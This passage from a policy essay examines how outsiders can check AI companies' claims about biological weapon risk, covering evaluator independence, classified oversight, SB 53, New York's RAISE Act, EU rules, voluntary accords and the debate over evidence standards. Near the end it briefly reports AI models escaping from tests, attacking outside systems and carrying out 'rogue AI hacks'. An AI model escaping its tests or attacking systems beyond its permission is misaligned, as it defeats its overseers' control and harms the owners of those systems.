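Kalkar and colleagues mainly object that current plans concentrate on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and neglect everyday harms. This objection has less force in biology, because biological weapons are among those catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues also belong to organisations that promote or carry out AI evaluation, which stand to gain work if the plans are widened.

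Their warning about staff is more relevant. There are few qualified evaluators, and many move in the same professional circles as the companies' employees and think in similar ways. Even if a licence requires evaluators to be financially independent, they may still have worked with the people they are checking.

### Legislators and auditors with security clearance

Only people with permission to see classified evidence can check it. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both houses of Parliament, oversees MI5 and can examine secret material. It could ask what evidence supported the director general's October warning about bioweapons. The intelligence committees of the US Congress could put similar questions to American agencies. The committees could find out how many independent sources support a judgement, whether one of those sources is a company's own report,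 and whether any analysts disagreed. The answers would often be safe to publish without the details behind them.

Iraq is a reason to expect only modest results from such checks. Members of Congress could read the classified 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons before they voted on the war, but congressional aides told the Washington Post in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond the summary. The commission that exposed the dependence on the informant Curveball had access to secret files but reported two years after the invasion. To check claims about AI-enabled biological risk, legislators would need scientific staff with security clearances and would need to ask their questions before a decision.

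### What laws and commitments require now

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main American disclosure law in force. It takes its approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended "trust but verify". The law's heaviest duties apply to developers of the most advanced models with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must publish their capability thresholds. With each new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

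A system card can satisfy this duty, so the law largely requires what the leading companies already do. The law does not specify sample sizes, baselines or error ranges, and a card could probably comply while omitting most of the details in the STREAM standard. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years so that an investigator could examine it later.

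The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon, but excludes information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. To apply the definition properly, a developer would need to compare its model's output with existing public sources, but the law doesn't require it to.

California's AI safety law also has narrow rules on incidents. A biological case generally has to be reported only if harm results, so the five cases of suspicious research that Anthropic disclosed in September would probably not have qualified. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law also did not cover OpenAI's hacking incident of summer 2026. Incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. The office must produce anonymised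 yearly summaries from January 2027, so none is due yet.

Nobody routinely checks what companies publish under SB 53. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's attorney general. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, a 2025 draft of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law doesn't require them.

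New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to disclose an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and lets a new state office write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office might use this power to request the missing details about tests. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to MoFo's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois has gone further on checking by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

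The EU relies more on regulators to check the evidence. DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act requires disclosure directly to regulators. The Act's duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and companies can sign the EU's code of practice for these models to show that they comply. Signatories must assess biological risks from their most capable models, send detailed reports to the EU's AI Office and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. They only have to publish summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risk. European officials may see more about a model's biological tests than anyone in California does, but scientists outside government see less of what the rules produce.

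Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the voluntary Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate", but the agreement sets no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A company that skips a biological test can say that testing was not appropriate, and outsiders have no deadline for judging whether a test is late.

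In October, President Trump and the leaders of several large AI companies signed the White House Accord on Superintelligence, which calls for independent assessments of risks including biosecurity. Panjabi (2026) writes in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* that the accord leaves companies largely responsible for deciding what the safeguards should be and when a risk is serious enough to act on.

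| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it gives outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Thresholds and summaries of risk assessments, possibly redacted |
| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Nothing yet |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Nothing yet |
| EU code of practice | In use; voluntary, but tied to a binding law | Some summaries; regulators get the full reports |
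| Paris Call | Signed in November 2026; voluntary | A promise of outside testing "where appropriate" |
| White House accord | Signed in October 2026; voluntary | A promise of independent assessments, largely on companies' terms |

### Proposals in the United States

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposal of 4 December 2026 for compulsory independent testing, points out that no federal law requires developers to assess a model's risks before release. Under the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July, licensed verifiers would assess the largest developers twice a year.

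*Deterrence by Resilience*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in August 2026, is the most detailed recent plan for biology. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, formerly President Biden's homeland security adviser, led the work. For models above set levels of computing power and biological capability, the plan would require biosecurity tests before release, monitoring for misuse afterwards, and incident reports. A federal body such as CAISI would set the testing standards. Companies that brought in independent auditors could receive tax credits, preference in government purchasing and some protection from lawsuits.

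Common standards would make results from different companies easier to compare, which neither system cards nor SB 53 achieves. But the main recommendations do not call for publishing the test results, so officials might get much better evidence without outside scientists learning much more. Protection from lawsuits also makes audit quality more important, because a company could use a weak audit to avoid liability.

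Another proposal from the Belfer Center would have the government license private auditors to enforce biological safeguards. Auditors paid by the companies they audit have a reason to be lenient. Kalkar and colleagues propose avoiding this conflict of interest by paying verifiers from a common fund.

California may act sooner. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations, not yet law, for state-written safety standards and mandatory independent testing during training, development and use. A law passed in September already lets the state designate verification organisations but does not require developers to use one.

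### Whether to wait for stronger evidence

Some researchers and politicians want better evidence before governments impose demanding rules. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that a risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy. That same year, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, and wrote that regulation must be based on empirical evidence and science.

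*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting for proof before requiring disclosure can become circular. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to release, so the proof may never reach governments. The paper notes that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation, and it criticises Bommasani and colleagues for not listing five authors' ties to AI businesses. It recommends starting with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document and report risks.

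The two sides are closer than they sound. Bommasani and colleagues also favour incident reporting and want policymakers to look into transparency requirements, and Casper and colleagues are not asking governments to ban models on a hunch. They disagree about how much proof governments need before imposing a burdensome restriction, and the history of claims about biological risk supports both views. In 2023 people argued for limits on open models partly because of a student exercise with no control group, and forecasters later overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. A strict law based on those beliefs could have seriously harmed research. But nobody was required to run the trial that corrected the forecasts.

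The tobacco comparison is also imperfect for biological risk. Cigarette makers denied that their product was dangerous, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have warned officials about theirs. An AI company that discloses results selectively could therefore exaggerate the risk as well as hide it. This strengthens the case for requiring companies to disclose their full results, but it also means the undisclosed evidence isn't necessarily alarming.

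Disclosure rules produce useful evidence only if they require the right information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. Two of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI. Newsom's office, however, justifies the new recommendations mainly with incidents in which models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems. SB 53 did not cover the best-known of these incidents. A first year of disclosures about biology does not appear to have changed anyone's mind in the same way.

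Panjabi suggests that governments decide in advance what evidence would make them act. In 2023, when bird flu killed a girl in Cambodia and infected her father, he advised against alerting the president at once, because officials had already chosen sustained spread between people as their trigger. For AI, one of his triggers is evidence that someone without advanced expertise has used it to solve experimental problems that used to require an expert's judgement. A laboratory trial could test for this. Panjabi does not say how many people would have to succeed, or how much better they would have to do than a group with only the internet. Without those numbers, officials could still argue about whether a result had met the trigger.
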